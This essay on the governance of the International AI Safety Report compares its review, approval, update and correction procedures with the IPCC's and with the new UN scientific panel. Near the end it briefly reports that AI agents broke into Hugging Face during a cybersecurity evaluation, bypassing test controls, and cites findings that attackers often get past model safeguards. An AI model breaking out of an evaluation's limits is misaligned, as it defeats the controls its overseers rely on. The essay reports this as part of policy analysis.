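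In its 2010 review of the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. Some of the statements were so vague that they would have been difficult to prove wrong.

The Report would do better to borrow the IPCC's labels for evidence and agreement than its likelihood terms, because the labels require no probabilities and the writers already make the necessary judgements. In 2025, for example, they wrote that experts agreed the AI systems of the time could not undermine human control but disagreed about whether future systems could. In the IPCC's terms, agreement was high about existing systems and low about future ones.

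### Forecasts and scenarios

The 2026 edition contains some probabilities in its section on what AI may be able to do by 2030. Bengio writes in the foreword that this edition adds OECD scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects experts' predictions, to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

One of the institute's forecasts concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Experts gave AI models a 50% chance of reaching at least 55% accuracy on its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and a 50% chance of reaching at least 75% accuracy by 2030. The edition gives only these combined figures, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

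The edition also cites a pilot study that is more informative about disagreement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked forecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up so much in the next few years that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, while "superforecasters", who are skilled at predicting events in many fields, gave 8%.

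The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. This figure presumably comes from the superforecasters, since the AI experts' estimate was already higher. Even on that assumption, they thought such a speed-up would probably not happen, so their doubts were about both how good AI would become at research and how much this would accelerate progress. An official learns much more from these numbers than from the statement that experts disagree, including how large the gap is and which development to watch for.

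Numbers also make it easier to see when a forecast was wrong. By December 2026, leading models were solving famous open problems in mathematics, so the forecast of 75% on undergraduate-level problems by 2030 looks far too cautious. The edition also projected from past trends that AI systems could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. By December 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

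The OECD does not assign probabilities to its four scenarios for 2030. In the first, progress stalls, and AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable and needs a lot of help. In the second, progress slows, and AI systems become useful assistants. In the third, progress continues, and AI systems can do many professional tasks that might take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

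Each scenario comes with possible causes and a historical parallel. For stalled progress, the parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

The OECD's analysis treats all four scenarios as plausible. This is a fair response to deep uncertainty, and the lists of causes give officials something to monitor, such as a sharp fall in investment. But because the scenarios range from stagnation to human-level AI, almost any outcome would fit one of them. A government with a limited budget cannot prepare equally for all four, so it would still have to estimate the odds itself.

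The section on loss of control has no comparable forecasts. Predictions about capabilities address only part of that dispute, because they don't cover whether AI systems would use those capabilities to undermine control or where people would deploy the systems. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of uncertainty estimates for future capabilities and behaviour among the section's evidence gaps.

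## Governments comment on the text but do not approve it

Members of the advisory panel can comment on drafts, and under the 2024 rulebook they could also have an objection printed. But neither they nor the governments that nominated them can approve or reject the finished text. At the IPCC, governments approve or reject every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front of each report.

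### How governments approve an IPCC summary

Delegates will argue for hours about one word of an IPCC report's summary because it is the part that most people read. According to *IPCC*, an article by Bomzan (2022) for the Third World Network, the summary of the 2022 volume on climate impacts has 35 pages, and the full volume has about 3,000. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter about the sessions, describes how the summary's sentences and figures end up in ministers' speeches, news coverage and climate negotiations.

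Before the session, governments send written comments on the draft summary, and the authors revise it. Government delegations and authors then meet for a week or two, in a session chaired by the scientists who lead the working group. Observer organisations can attend, but journalists generally can't. Each sentence is shown on a screen, and any delegation can propose changing or cutting it. The authors check each proposal against the chapters. There is no vote, and the chair moves on only when no government objects. If a disagreement continues, a smaller group of delegates and authors meets separately to look for wording that everyone can accept.

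According to the IPCC (2024), the authors are there to ensure that changes are scientifically robust and consistent with the underlying report. In practice, this lets them refuse a sentence during line-by-line approval if their chapters don't support it. They have much less power over deletions, because a summary already leaves out most of what is in the chapters and is usually still consistent with them after losing another sentence. A government that dislikes a true statement can therefore keep objecting until everyone else gives up on it.

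Governments treat the rest of the report differently, as the table shows.

| Level of endorsement | What it applies to | How governments discuss the text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summary for Policymakers | Line by line, with the authors |
| Adoption | The longer part of a Synthesis Report, which combines several volumes | Section by section, with the authors |
| Acceptance | The chapters and the Technical Summary | As a whole |

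By accepting a report, governments agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject, but they don't negotiate its wording. The working group first approves the summary and accepts the chapters. The full Panel of member governments then accepts the report and notes any substantial disagreements, but it can't change the approved summary.

After acceptance, authors can still edit the chapters to make them consistent with the approved summary. This seems backwards, since a summary should follow the text it summarises. The IPCC limits the risk by requiring authors to identify these changes in writing.

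### What approval does to the text

The best-known dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary of the IPCC Working Group III volume on reducing emissions. The draft had figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income. Several governments objected because negotiations for what became the Paris Agreement were under way, and they feared that other countries would use the figures to demand more from the better-off developing countries. The delegates couldn't agree on a version, so the figures were dropped from the summary. They stayed in the Technical Summary and the chapters, which governments accept without editing.

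Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained about the same session in an open letter. He wrote that governments had agreed to his section of the summary only after removing almost three quarters of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples, and that only text no government found uncomfortable remained. He suggested calling the document a summary *by* policymakers.

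*Political implications of data presentation* (2014), by Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who also wrote for the volume, is more sympathetic to the governments. It argues that the choice of how to group countries has political consequences. The same carbon dioxide emissions look different when sorted by national income, by region or per person. On this view, the delegates had noticed a value judgement that the authors had treated as a technical choice. This is a fair defence of the objection but a weaker defence of the outcome, because the governments could have asked for a second grouping alongside the first. Instead, the summary included neither.

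The 2014 session may not be typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach et al., 2016) compared successive drafts of several summaries and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer, which doesn't fit the idea that governments mostly cut. But length is a crude measure, because delegates can also weaken a finding by adding qualifications. The study is partly an insider's account, since co-author Christopher Field had helped lead an IPCC working group.

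The evidence from a 2023 session is also mixed. Governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the Synthesis Report that closed the sixth assessment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin was the only media outlet allowed to observe, so most of what outsiders know comes from its account. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded from that account that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had succeeded in weakening the message. But IISD, the institute that publishes the bulletin, reported that no single delegation dominated the discussions. Both can be true because every government has to agree, so a country can remove a sentence without dominating the meeting, and several countries can each remove a different one.

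The session also ended 49 hours late, which led to complaints about a "lack of inclusivity". Delegates tend to settle the hardest passages at the end, and small delegations are more likely than large ones to have left by then to catch flights. A rule that gives every government an equal say can therefore favour governments whose delegates are able to stay.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. The participants liked the idea of a body like the IPCC that would compare independently built risk models and communicate an overall view. But they thought the IPCC's need for consensus had made it "vulnerable to political pressure" from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that its reports had historically understated the pace of climate change. They expected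 a similar body for AI to face similar pressure, because AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

This is the opinion of people who work on AI risk, not a study of the IPCC. The paper gives no figures to show that the IPCC's reports were too cautious or that governments were the cause. Scientists' own fear of seeming alarmist could produce the same caution without government pressure. The paper's view that IPCC-style consensus is a hazard is still relevant because Malcolm Murray, one of its three main authors, was a chapter lead on the Report's 2026 edition.

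### The disclaimer and the forewords

The Report's organisers borrowed several principles from the IPCC but left out government approval of the text. Under the UK government's rulebook, governments do not vote on the Report or sign it, and Bengio decides the final wording.

A disclaimer at the front of each edition distinguishes the report's content from the views of the governments that supported it. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues stated that the report "does not represent the views" of the Chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or any government that supported its development. The first Key Update, in October 2025, has the same sentence. The second Key Update, a month later, changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent", and the 2026 edition keeps the new version.

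The new wording is more accurate. Read literally, the old sentence meant that neither Bengio nor any government agreed with the report, which can't have been the intention. The new sentence allows for a government that agrees with the whole report, but still doesn't commit any government to anything. The organisers haven't explained the change, which may have been only a copy-editor's correction.

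Ministers wrote forewords to both full editions. In 2025, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the UK wrote one together. In 2026, Kanishka Narayan of the UK and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India wrote one each. The UK hosts most of the secretariat, and France and India were each about to host the next summit. No other government has contributed a foreword.

The forewords praise the project but commit the ministers to very little. Chappaz and Kyle called the first edition a "landmark report" and a "global reference point", and Narayan called the second "an essential tool for policymakers". In their joint foreword, Chappaz and Kyle agreed that AI had become more capable, but they emphasised the finding that experts still disagree about where AI is heading and how large its effects will be, which a minister can accept without having to act.

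Vaishnaw went a little further and wrote that "our global risk management frameworks are still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. He presents this as fact, and it is close to the report's own assessment. In the same foreword, he also calls responsible openness of AI models essential, which is the sort of policy position the report's writers have to avoid. Readers could easily mistake it for part of the report's message because the foreword comes a few pages before the executive summary.

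An IPCC summary does not need such forewords to show that governments accept it. In 2021, for example, governments, including those of oil exporters, approved a sentence saying, in these or very similar words, that human influence has "unequivocally" warmed the planet. No minister has approved a sentence in the Report in a comparable way.

### The United States leaves the list

The January 2025 edition lists Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as the American member of the panel. Although the edition came out nine days after President Trump took office, the writers had finished in early December 2024, so any American comments on it must have come mostly from the Biden administration.

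The new administration didn't leave the panel at once. In July 2025, the UK government's list still had an American member, Abby Warren, from the same department. The two Key Updates, published that October and November, both describe a panel with representatives from 30 countries, a total that must include the United States. The February 2026 edition lists 29 countries, with only the United States missing. Unless the Key Updates repeated an old figure, the United States left between November and the beginning of February, when the text was nearly or completely finished.

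Bengio confirmed the change in an interview when the edition came out, saying that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. He didn't seem greatly troubled, since the report doesn't depend on American support, but he said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Department of Commerce did not respond to the journalist's questions, and the US government does not appear to have given a reason elsewhere.

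American officials may have disliked something in the text, such as the passages on the limits of companies' safeguards, or the administration may have wanted to keep its name off an international document about AI, whatever it said. The second explanation seems more likely. The United States had already declared its opposition to all multilateral AI governance at the UN, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and in January 2026 it withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. A government that objected only to certain passages could have named them, and might have had its objections printed as a differing view if that option was still available.

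But the officials who commented on the drafts presumably thought the work was worth their time. The planning phase ended in July 2025, so the drafts they saw probably date from the second half of that year, when the administration's general position was already clear. Neither side has given an explanation, but perhaps the specialists at the Department of Commerce wanted to take part and someone more senior decided against it.

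It is also unclear what the United States declined to sign. The American and British governments refused to sign the closing declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but that was a political statement with a published list of signatories. The Report has no such list, the rulebook doesn't mention signatures, and the 2026 edition has no page where governments endorse the text. The word "sign" may be the journalist's rather than Bengio's, because it appears in a paraphrase.

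The simplest interpretation is that the organisers asked governments whether they would appear in the published list, and the United States said no. Its absence from the list is the only visible difference between it and the other 29 countries. If this is what happened, being listed has become a mild form of endorsement, which contradicts the disclaimer next to the list. The other possibility is that governments confirm their support privately, under an unpublished procedure. In that case, the procedure should be public, because the rulebook's first principle is that the process should be "open and publicly known" (paragraph 3).

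The American departure also left the published record incomplete. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but the edition's lists of panel members and reviewers don't mention the US government. Readers can't learn from the edition that American officials saw the text or what they asked Bengio's team to change. The names of the other governments' nominees are published.

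### What "backed by" means

The American refusal makes it more important to know what the other governments have agreed to. Bengio's office worded its press release with some care. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes the Report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel", to which over 30 countries and international bodies had nominated members.

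Taken literally, this means that the panel backs the report, not that the countries do. Even that claim is unclear, because the panel never votes on the text and a person can give "technical feedback only" on a report they think is poor. The office probably meant only that the panel had helped with the work.

It is easy to mistake a government's participation for approval. One news story described the edition as backed by 30 countries and international organisations, including China. China has a nominee on the panel, but there is no sign that its government has endorsed any of the findings.

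The press release's figure of "more than 30 countries and international organisations" is correct only because it adds three organisations to 29 countries. The first full edition and both Key Updates gave the countries and the organisations separately. Combining them let the organisers keep the number above 30 after the United States had left, and a hurried reader may take it to mean more than 30 countries. The organisers don't seem to have been hiding anything, though, because Bengio and colleagues gave the exact figures on Bengio's website three days after publication.

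Twenty-nine governments and three international bodies each nominated someone to comment on the drafts, but none of them was bound by the result. This is weaker support than "backed by" suggests. Still, if governments can leave the list, as the United States did, then those that stayed have at least shown that they don't mind being associated with the project, though most of them probably made no active decision about it.

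### Whether approval would be worth the cost

People who defend government approval of IPCC summaries think it gives governments a stake in the findings. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes government endorsement as a key element of the IPCC's perceived success, because approving the summaries turns member states into active participants in the assessment. The IPCC itself argues that going through the text with the people who will use it makes the statements more direct and less ambiguous. Officials who have spent a week on a summary also know it well enough to explain it to ministers.

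Government approval also makes findings more credible, on AI as much as on the climate. Readers have good reason to take a sentence seriously when governments with opposite interests have all tried to weaken it and failed. If the US and Chinese governments had both approved a finding that existing safeguards don't reliably stop skilled attackers, a company or a minister would find it much harder to dismiss than the same finding from Bengio's team alone.

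However, approval binds governments less than this suggests. In October 2018, they approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming after a week of negotiations that *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) describes as hectic. The United States did not block the summary but refused to endorse the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in blocking a text that would have "welcomed" the report. In January 2026, it announced that it would leave the IPCC. So approval doesn't stop a government from withholding support or leaving, though it makes this more conspicuous. The other delegations saw the United States refuse in 2018, whereas its refusal to sign the 2026 Report became known through an interview.

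Government approval would take considerable time, though the session itself would be a small part of it. Governments took two weeks to approve the 35 pages of the IPCC's 2022 summary, or 2.5 pages a day. In 2023, they approved 36 pages in seven days, about five pages a day, according to *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023). At those speeds, they could approve the three-page executive summary of the Report's 2026 edition in about a day.

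Preparation would take much longer with a government review like the IPCC's. The IPCC's rules (2018) normally give governments at least eight weeks to review a draft. In 2026, the Report came out about nine weeks after its evidence deadline, so adding an eight-week review at the end would nearly double that gap. Another eight weeks would have delayed the first full edition until after the Paris summit. The writers could instead finish earlier, but the evidence would then be older at publication.

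Approval would also give governments a new way to protect their own companies. For example, a footnote in the second Key Update names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the developers that added safeguards against the misuse of their new models for biological weapons. If governments had approved the text line by line, an American delegate could have argued that a summary for policymakers does not need company names. The writers could have shown that the footnote was accurate, but it would have been harder to show that it was necessary. Because approval requires consensus, the footnote might well have been removed.

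A voting rule would reduce this problem, because one country couldn't block a report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that the council it proposed for the UN's scientific panel on AI should aim for consensus on the final report but be able to approve it by a two-thirds majority. Its reasons were that AI raises a wider range of issues than a traditional scientific panel handles, and that the UN General Assembly already decides its most important questions this way. But two thirds of governments could still vote to remove a sentence that the scientists knew to be correct.

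Jackson and colleagues describe a trade-off without claiming to resolve it. Wide participation can make an assessment more legitimate, but it makes consensus harder and gives governments openings to apply pressure. A small specialist body works faster but may struggle to win trust or get the information it needs. At present, the Report is much closer to the second kind. That seems right for a document that has to be finished before each summit, in a field that can change before 29 delegations agree on a sentence. Government approval of the wording could also weaken readers' belief that the scientists wrote what they thought, which is the Report's main asset.

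Bengio could get some of the benefits of approval by borrowing the IPCC's weaker procedure, acceptance. Once the text was final, he could ask each government whether it accepted the edition as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account of the evidence, and publish the answers. Governments could reply after publication, so their replies would not delay the Report or change its text. During drafting, some might threaten to withhold acceptance unless the writers softened a passage, but Bengio could refuse. Many governments might not answer, which would be useful to know when the organisers next describe the Report as backed by more than 30 countries and organisations.

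## Keeping the report current and correcting it

An edition of the Report starts to go out of date before it is published. For each of the two full editions, eight or nine weeks passed between the evidence deadline and publication. The UK government's rulebook doesn't set an interval between editions and only asks the secretariat to "explore options for delivering reports beyond 2024" (paragraph 13).

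The organisers also need a way to correct claims that were wrong from the start, and to reach the people who have already used them.

### The o3 note

Writing on the first full edition finished on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced early results for o3, a model that can use extra computing power to reason through a problem before it answers. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning, o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored about 5%.

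It was too late to rewrite the chapters and send them out for review again, so Bengio added his Chair's note. He wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought such a result on an abstract reasoning test was out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up, with possible consequences for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. But he pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how well o3 did on practical work. He added that readers of the edition's risk assessments should bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote them.

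The edition gives no sign that anyone reviewed the note. Bengio mentions R1, a model that DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, so he must have finished the note in the nine days before publication. He may well have shown it to colleagues, but the panel's members must have had very little time to read it and object.

The note was awkward because it used one person's reading of a company's announcement to qualify risk assessments that about 100 people had worked on. Bengio had also warned publicly about extreme risks from rapid AI progress, so a sceptic could suspect that he was quick to see the results as significant. Still, the alternatives were worse. Leaving o3 out would have made the edition look out of date on the day it was published, and adding the results to the chapters would have presented unreviewed text as reviewed, whereas readers could at least see whose opinion the note was.

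The note's main inference has held up well. Nine months later, the first Key Update attributed most of the year's progress to new ways of training models to reason step by step and to giving them more computing power when they run, rather than simply to larger models. Some of OpenAI's results, which Bengio had rightly called early, held up less well. In December 2024, the company announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI measured about 10% for the version released in April 2025, probably in part because that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested and used less computing power.

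Bengio could ask two or three senior advisers who disagree with each other to read a future note of this kind and sign any objections they have. That would take days rather than weeks.

### The two Key Updates

Later in 2025, the organisers introduced Key Updates as a more regular way to keep the report current. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), they did so because the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report.

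The first update, published on 15 October 2025, covers new AI capabilities and their implications for risk. It has about 20 pages before its references, compared with about 150 in the 2026 edition. Besides familiar subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, it discusses AI companions, which are chatbots that people form ongoing personal relationships with. The 2026 edition later covered AI companions in its section on human autonomy.

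The second update came out on 25 November and deals with safeguards and risk management. It found that skilled attackers who get ten tries can still bypass a model's safeguards about half the time. All 13 of its writers, including the two leads, also worked on the 2026 edition, 11 as writers and two as consultants. The update probably took less work to produce because the team could reuse much of the research. The overlap also means that the update was not an independent check on the 2026 edition, which followed ten weeks later.

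The Key Updates seem to have had a lighter review than the full editions. The panel gave technical feedback on both, and the second also lists 23 senior advisers. But neither lists civil society or industry reviewers, whereas the full editions do. The second thanks only three people by name for their support, comments and feedback.

The update also doesn't mention the four Australian contributors that the Australian Government lists. The Australian page may have confused the update with the 2026 edition, whose industry reviewers include one of the four, Harmony Intelligence. If the page is right, the organisers consulted outside groups without naming them. Readers of a document about companies' safeguards would want to know that a company had commented on it, particularly as the chart of successful attacks uses rates that AI developers reported themselves.

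A lighter review is reasonable for a short document that has to appear quickly, but the Key Updates weren't especially quick. The first came eight and a half months after the first full edition and more than ten months after that edition's evidence deadline. The o3 note was therefore the Report's most recent assessment for most of 2025.

No third Key Update appears to have come out by early December 2026, ten months after the second full edition. The Australian government's page, revised in June 2026, still lists two. The organisers may be saving their effort for the next full edition, but they had good reason to publish something sooner. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The 2026 edition had treated similar misbehaviour mainly as a laboratory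 finding. By 21 September, the UN Panel had responded with a public warning about safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

The team could probably write an update on a single event within a month or two, since Mila allowed only one or two weeks for interim report sections of up to ten pages. Reviewing the update would take longer than writing it.

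### How quickly one finding aged

At the front of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" do some programming jobs on which a person would spend around 30 minutes. A year earlier, the limit had been less than ten minutes. By December 2026, the best models often completed tasks that would take a programmer a day or more.

Taken at face value, a rise from half an hour to an eight-hour working day in about a year is a 16-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months. By comparison, tripling from ten minutes to half an hour in a year means doubling every seven or eight months.

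But "reliably" and "often" are different standards. The half-hour figure seems to be based on a success rate of about 80%. In 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 25 minutes at that rate, but tasks of more than two hours at a 50% success rate. If "often" means about half the time, the increase from GPT-5 to a full working day is between three and four times, not 16. The edition's finding is badly out of date either way, but how badly depends on the success rate, which the front page doesn't give.

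Other findings have gone out of date more slowly. The same page reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. By December 2026, more than a billion people used AI, but the difference would hardly change any government's plans. The writers therefore don't need to update the whole text at the same rate. A short table on the Report's website, listing perhaps ten figures that change quickly, with the date and method of each, would solve much of the problem between editions.

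### The IPCC's slower cycle

A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, so since 2023 Piers Forster of the University of Leeds and many colleagues have published yearly updates of the main climate indicators, such as emissions and human-caused warming. They follow the IPCC's methods as closely as they can and publish in a peer-reviewed journal, but they work outside the IPCC, and no government approves their figures.

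The IPCC's evidence is older at publication than the Report's. For the physical science volume of the sixth assessment, authors could use papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021, and the volume appeared more than six months later, in August. The IPCC also publishes special reports on single subjects between assessments, but these go through the usual expert review and government approval. Governments agreed on the outline of the report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2016 and approved its summary two years later. The Bletchley summit and the AI Report's second Key Update were also two years apart.

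A slow cycle does less harm in climate science because the central findings change slowly. In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. The Report's half-hour figure, by contrast, was out of date ten months after publication.

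### Correcting mistakes

The IPCC has a more developed procedure for corrections than the International AI Safety Report, though only because of an embarrassing mistake. Its 2007 volume on climate impacts put the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article quoting an Indian glaciologist. Glaciologists later calculated in a letter to *Science* that, to disappear by 2035, the ice would have had to melt about 25 times as fast as it had in the previous four decades.

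The claim had been through the IPCC's review, during which the Japanese government asked how certain it was, but the authors kept it. Outsiders know about this because the IPCC publishes review comments. In January 2010, almost three years after the volume came out, the IPCC acknowledged that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The error helped prompt the InterAcademy Council's review later that year.

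In May 2011, the IPCC adopted a protocol for handling possible errors, which anyone can report. The leaders of the working group responsible for the text decide what to do about each report, with help from the chapter's authors, and the IPCC publishes confirmed corrections on its website. The protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It excludes differences of opinion and findings that newer research has superseded.

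By this definition, the missing asterisks on papers by Google and OpenAI researchers are errors, but the half-hour figure is not. A reader who noticed the omission could write to the general enquiries address in the 2026 edition, but the rulebook has no procedure for deciding whether the reader was right or for telling anyone else.

The change logs for the Report's pages on the UK government's website don't record any corrections to the text. As of October 2025, the page for the first full edition (2025) had two entries, one for publication and one for translations of the executive summary. The page for the interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, also had two, the second for a link to the Report's new website. The government has marked the page for the 2025 edition as "withdrawn" only because the Report has moved. The word doesn't indicate serious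 faults here, as it usually does for a scientific paper.

The organisers may have published corrections on the new website, or nobody may have reported a mistake that needed one. But several hundred pages on a fast-moving subject probably contain some factual errors, and some errors come from the sources. For example, the first Key Update cites an analysis by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in a well-known AI test were probably wrong. Writers who had quoted scores on that test might need to add a warning. They would also have to check the translations, since the government published the 2025 executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish.

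A new edition can correct an old one, but readers may not notice. The 2026 edition has a page of key developments since the previous edition, all of them changes in AI or in how people use and govern it. It doesn't list statements the writers have changed their minds about. In November 2025, the second Key Update said that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks. The 2026 edition says that 12 companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025. Both statements can be true, but a reader can't tell whether the writers found a mistake or just preferred the new wording.

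On 5 February 2026, two days after the second full edition came out, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report reissued its press release under a notice that the text had changed, with additional details at the end.

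## Who hosts the report, and the separate UN panel

The Report has no treaty, member states or permanent host. When the first full edition came out in January 2025, the British government promised in a press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, to keep supplying the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The government set no deadline and didn't specify who has to agree. It listed the network of national AI safety institutes and talks under the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, among the discussions that would inform the choice.

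A year later, in February 2026, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report still said that the British government had commissioned the work and that the secretariat was in the UK AI Security Institute. A British minister could therefore end most of the Report's support with a budget decision. The IPCC depends less on any one government. It carried on after losing its American funding because it has many other members.

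### Whether there will be a third edition

As of early December 2026, neither the British government nor Bengio's office appears to have announced a third edition, a chair for it or funding. Work may be continuing in private. In January 2025 the government announced on publication day that Bengio would stay on for that year, but no similar notice seems to have followed the second edition. If nothing has changed, the UK is still committed to providing a secretariat, though its 2025 promise didn't cover the writers' pay.

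The next AI summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Both full editions came out about two weeks before a summit, so a third would be due in early June. Planning for the second edition began a year before publication, so on the same schedule, planning for the third should have started by mid-2026. But the interim report came out only fifteen weeks after its rulebook, so a team that started in February 2027 could still produce a shorter report.

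### Possible hosts

In 2024, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and their co-authors proposed that the UN produce a broad, slower assessment and that independent scientists produce an annual one on advanced AI. The UN can involve nearly every government, which matters for a report on how AI affects whole societies, while a small independent team can publish every year. The plan is more useful for dividing up the subject than for finding a host, because independent scientists still need someone to pay them and employ the secretariat.

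The network of AI safety institutes has the technical knowledge to host the report. Some of its members test models before release. The American institute has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Moving the report to the network would also be easy, since most of the secretariat already works at the British institute, and several governments could share the cost.

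But the institutes are mostly government bodies, and they would be publishing assessments of evidence they had partly produced. The network also started in 2024 with only ten members, not including China. A report from this network would probably be competent, but many governments would see it as the work of a Western-led group. It might be better for the network to help pay for the Report than to host it.

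The UN is the other obvious candidate, but it now has a panel of its own.

### How the UN Panel works

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) on 26 August 2025. Under the General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN Panel produces one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees a need. Like the Report, its annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The UN Panel's remit excludes military AI.

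The UN panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during an open call in September and October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended a list, and the General Assembly appointed everyone on it in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the 40 come from 37 countries, according to Mila.

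This process is more open than the one for the Report's advisory panel, where a person needs a government or an international body to nominate them. Candidates for the UN Panel must disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so. The Report has no published rule this specific. But the UN Panel has not published its members' declarations, a complaint made in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Mila's rule for the interim report would have barred all four from writing that report.

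The resolution contains no rules for drafting, review or settling disagreements, so the panel has to write its own. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The developing countries had wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed this.

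When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members, the British representative urged them to agree on and publish how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). This was good advice, which the UK could also apply to the Report's own rulebook. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues were still asking the UN Panel to publish a method for reaching conclusions when members disagree.

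Governments do not approve the UN Panel's texts. The resolution includes no approval step, and the UN states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The co-chairs can hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the panel is not obliged to act on them.

Governments do have power over the panel's future. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue its terms of reference during the session that opens in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029. The panel could lose its mandate if it angers many governments, and its members know this. Its funding is also uncertain because it relies on voluntary contributions and whatever staff the UN can spare. Tucker and colleagues list the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, but the panel's report gives no amounts.

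### What the UN Panel has published

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines and a Nobel Peace Prize winner. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, 17 weeks later and days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sorts its findings into seven areas, ranging from science and the economy to human rights and child safety. The report is mainly about general-purpose AI, but it gives far more space to benefits than Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report. It also covers the environment and the AI divide between countries, and the International AI Safety Report dropped its sections on both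 in 2026. This supports Bengio's explanation that a narrower Report would complement the UN's work.

The division of labour is far from strict, though. Tucker and colleagues objected that the UN Panel, too, had emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and paid much less attention to the harms of existing systems. They also thought it had played down its disagreements. According to its disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, but readers can't tell from this which points members disputed.

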